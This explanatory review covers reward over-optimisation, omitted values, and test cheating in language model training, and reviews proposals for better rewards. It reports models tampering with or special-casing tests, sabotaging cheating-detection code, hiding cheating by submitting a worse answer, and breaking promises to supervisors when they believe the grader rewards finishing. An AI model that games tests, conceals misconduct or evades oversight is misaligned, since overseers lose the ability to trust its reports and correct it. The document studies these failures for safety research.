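Measuring over-optimisation directly would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models on the results. They then optimised a language model against each small model and scored its answers with the gold model.

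The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the largest gain is 1.25, at d = 2.5. Choosing the best of N answers gives a divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, so this peak corresponds to an N of about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the final d.

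Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the peak.

Random error in the score can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average, and one that scores 8 points above is 4 points better. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the answers that strong optimisation finds.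 *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a score is wrong by the same amount for every answer, which does no harm because the ranking is still correct. The paper also cites work showing that quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to what optimisation favours.

In recent experiments, the gold score has sometimes levelled off and sometimes fallen. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that it levelled off, although between 41% and 66% of the final gain in the learned score was not supported by the gold score. One reward model favoured confident details and another favoured displays of diligence, and neither checked facts. Depending on these flaws, the language models learned either to invent details about things that don't exist or to deflect factual questions.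 Audits reduced the problem, but when they targeted samples above a threshold, slightly more samples than expected fell just below it. This is an early sign that models can learn to avoid a predictable check.

The damage was much greater in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model to reason about law. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Much of the harm came early in the 476-step run. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the divergence stayed below 0.01. The best-of-N experiments by Gao and colleagues reached a divergence of about 10, so a divergence limit of that size would not have protected this model.

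Breaking a score into pass/fail items doesn't prevent over-optimisation if the reward adds them up. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained with medical rubrics and also scored on a separate, harder test. This second score, the gold score, peaked at 31.2% at about step 240. By step 600 it had fallen below that level, while the training judge's score had risen to 72%. With science rubrics, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out part of the rubric during training so that the model can't tune its answers to a fixed list.

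More human feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among answers of random quality using a limited number of comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The gain is limited by whichever is smaller, K (the amount of optimisation) or log M, where M is the number of comparisons. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a designer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. The formula also suggests that ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

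Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The prediction explained 99.2% of the variation for their smallest reward model, although a formula using log M without the square root did almost as well. They selected or reweighted existing answers and used a model in place of human judges, so the law still needs testing with people and with reinforcement learning.

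Avoiding a separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. It also reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

### What happens to values the score omits

A score can be accurate and still cause harm by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when this is inevitable. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. A robot maximises an objective that covers only some of the attributes.

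One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. Limited space and attention mean that the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with the values in the top row and none of them can fall below 0:

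| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's objective | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does good, because revenue and engagement start out too low. But it keeps increasing them past the best balance, until no diversity or well-being remains. It doesn't settle while diversity is above its minimum, because it can still reduce diversity a little more and use the freed space to increase revenue.

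Their main theorem shows when the loss has no limit. Name any level of well-being, however low, and a robot that optimises an incomplete objective completely will eventually push the person below it. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The objective is fixed, continuous and always increases with each attribute it includes.
- Reducing any attribute always frees some resources for the others.
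- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to be disastrous.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. This holds, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute matters less and less relative to the resources it uses.

The theorem covers every optimisation algorithm, but only objectives that meet its assumptions. A pass/fail goal breaks the first assumption because it stops increasing once it is met. An agent with such a goal may still harm what the goal omits, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will. A satisficer may also avoid this harm by stopping before the harmful stage.

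Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. If the robot can keep every omitted attribute constant, any gain on its objective is a real gain, which supports the idea behind impact penalties. The person can also keep changing the objective so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right choice until all four quantities reach 5, and then the person has to change the objective or stop the system. Changing the objective works only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective.

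Rewarding an agent for something useful only as a means can be as harmful as leaving an end out of its objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward of this kind can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a broom gets a reward of 100 for each cauldron it fills, which takes 1,000 steps, and its designer adds a bonus of 5 for every step it spends holding a full bucket. Filling cauldrons averages 0.1 per step before the bonus. Standing still with a full bucket averages 5, so the broom never pours.

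### Passing the test without doing the task

A pass/fail reward is the same for every pass, so it reinforces cheating whenever cheating passes. This can get worse as tasks get harder. Suppose a coding model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem. It tries honestly in 990 of them and passes about five times (0.5%). In the other ten it tampers with the tests and passes nine times. Cheating makes up 1% of the attempts but about two-thirds of the rewarded ones. An easier problem, with hundreds of honest passes, would hardly encourage cheating.

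*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this kind of cheating by giving models coding tasks with tests altered to contradict the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so any model that passed a task had cheated on it. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version, which altered a single test in each problem and drew its problems from real software projects. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, or redefined when two values count as equal. Hiding the tests from the models nearly eliminated the cheating, but it also removed feedback that an honest programmer would use.

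*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested whether models learn such tricks without being told to. It trained them in four games, each with a loophole. In one game the measure of success was misleading, and in others the model could tamper with its reward or grade its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes.

Learning to cheat on tests can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In a 2025 study from Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks with weak tests. One trick was to end the program early with an exit code that signals success. Once the model had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting cheating,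 it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

One remedy was to say in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that much of the harm comes from what the model learns about itself when it breaks a rule. But the prompt doesn't fix the test, and the model still hasn't learned to do the task.

Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a copy of the model to cheat on tests, the copy's average grader gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less after similar training.

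A low rate of detected cheating can be misleading. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Penalising only the visible signs of cheating would encourage such concealment, as it did in Google's accident with written reasoning.

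### Doing the minimum and ignoring the rest

An agent can also pass a test without cheating and still do poor work. A pass/fail reward gives nothing for quality beyond the test, and most training includes some penalty for time or length. Suppose a pass earns 1, and a careful program passes 98% of the time with an effort penalty of 0.05, while a careless one passes 97% of the time with a penalty of 0.01. The careful program averages 0.93 and the careless one 0.96, so training favours the careless one. Stopping at the required level is exactly what the owner of a cauldron wants, but for software that other people must maintain, the test leaves out much of what matters.

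A condition can also omit something more important than quality. Højmark and colleagues tested this with a task that a model could complete only by using a forbidden tool, after it had explicitly promised a supervisor not to. As before, they trained copies of the model on invented documents. In one version the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other the roles were reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

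| Stage of o3's training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the other model when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and less honest when it believed otherwise. A test that appeared to reward honesty would therefore have made the late model look safer. Adding honesty to the pass condition would help when the model expected a check, but might not when it believed nobody was checking.

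### How much depends on the form of the reward?

None of these experiments varied only the form of the reward. The studies of over-optimisation mostly used learned scores for written answers, while the studies of cheating mostly used tests of computer code. The tasks, graders and models also differed, so we can't tell how much of each failure comes from the choice between a score and a pass/fail test.

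A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same coding tasks, rewarding one copy for each test it passed and the other only for passing them all. Hidden tests would show which copy cheated more. The result is hard to predict. Partial credit rewards honest progress on hard problems, which should make cheating a smaller share of the rewarded attempts, but it also rewards a model for faking a single test.

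*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, although it varied the reward model's training data instead of the form of the reward. One reward model learned only from an expert's numerical scores, while another also learned from the expert's written comments. The model trained on scores alone was much less robust, and over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round. New feedback corrected the reward model each time, but the language model soon exploited it again. Scores alone seem to lack information that would make a reward model harder to exploit.

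According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, designers commonly replace a pass/fail measure with a more detailed reward. An agent for a pass/fail task may therefore have been trained on an open-ended score, and its failures may result from that score. This makes it even harder to compare the failures of the two kinds of objective.

### Proposals for better rewards and satisfied agents

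Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers put far too little effort into choosing rewards. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, while the rest covers how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can completely change what a system learns. A program that earns 1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing learns to win, but if the signs are swapped, it becomes an expert at losing.

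Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. A program can penalise only the lies it detects, so this sensible-sounding penalty is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous. Byrnes suggests studying how the brain's innate rewards lead people to feel compassion and follow norms. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement, and expects them to be harder to align than today's language models. Byrnes identifies a neglected problem but does not claim to have a reward function that solves it.

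Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) assumes that training will sometimes produce unintended goals. Some of these may be easy to satisfy. For example, if a model's goal is a high score from its grader, its developer can simply give it one. The essay compares such a goal to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can lead almost anyone to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

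The proposed procedure has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a realistic task and a neutral outcome, such as an average reward, that the AI will receive if the developer catches it misbehaving.
2. The AI chooses between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The gamble offers, say, a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome.
3. The developer adjusts the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two.
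4. During normal use, the AI receives that payment unless the developer catches it undermining control. It can also earn a small bonus for good work.

If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the AI and the best cheap outcome is worth 1, the payment is worth 0.99. An AI that is sure of being paid would gain by rebelling only if its chance of success were above 99%. If it is only 80% sure that the developer will keep paying, that threshold drops to about 79% (0.8 × 0.99), so its trust in the developer matters as much as the size of the payment.

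Giving the AI enough of what it wants doesn't turn it into a satisficer. It still compares its options, but it has little left to gain from the bad ones. The essay suggests this could be especially useful for safety research that people can't easily check. An AI that no longer needs a high score might put more effort into doing the work well.

Redwood Research acknowledges that payments don't satisfy ambitious goals, such as gaining long-term influence, and could make them more prominent. If 90% of an AI's unintended motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first part leaves the AI motivated mainly by the desire for power, although it would still have a payment to lose. Redwood adds that a system much more powerful than humanity might take control anyway. A satisfied AI might also become lazy. Developers could test for this, but training the AI to work harder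 might make it harder to satisfy.

It may also be difficult to find out what an AI wants. In two small trials described in the essay, Claude Opus 4.6 largely denied having any hidden preferences to satisfy. It may have had none, or it may have thought that admitting to them would be unwelcome. The proposal's logic is clear, but these trials are not evidence that it works.

### Failures, signs and remedies

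The table lists the failures that each choice makes more likely. The rows on how the agent picks rest mainly on theory and small simulations, while the rows on scores and tests also draw on evidence from trained language models.

| Choice | Failure | Cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More is better | Over-optimisation | Optimisation finds answers that the score overrates | The score rises while an independent measure stalls or falls | Stop earlier, collect new feedback, audit unpredictably |
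| More is better | Loss of omitted values | The agent moves resources to whatever the score includes | Unscored quantities keep falling | Update the objective, limit side effects |
| Met or not met | Cheating on the test | The test accepts results that the designer would reject | The agent passes impossible tasks or fails hidden tests | Hide or vary the tests, include tasks with no honest solution |
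| Met or not met | Minimal or harmful success | The condition omits quality, honesty or other values | Results pass but people reject them | Add essential conditions, have people review passing work |
| Agent picks the best policy | Endless effort or precautions | A slightly better policy is nearly always available | The agent keeps working after it succeeds | Penalise effort, accept a fixed chance of success |
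| Agent accepts any good enough policy | Excessive or harmful plans | The threshold doesn't rank the acceptable policies | Behaviour depends on the order of search or on how the agent breaks ties | Add an upper bound, stay close to trusted behaviour |
| Any reward used in training | The agent acquires an unintended goal | Different goals can earn the same reward | Behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader | Test for grader-following during training, satisfy cheap goals |
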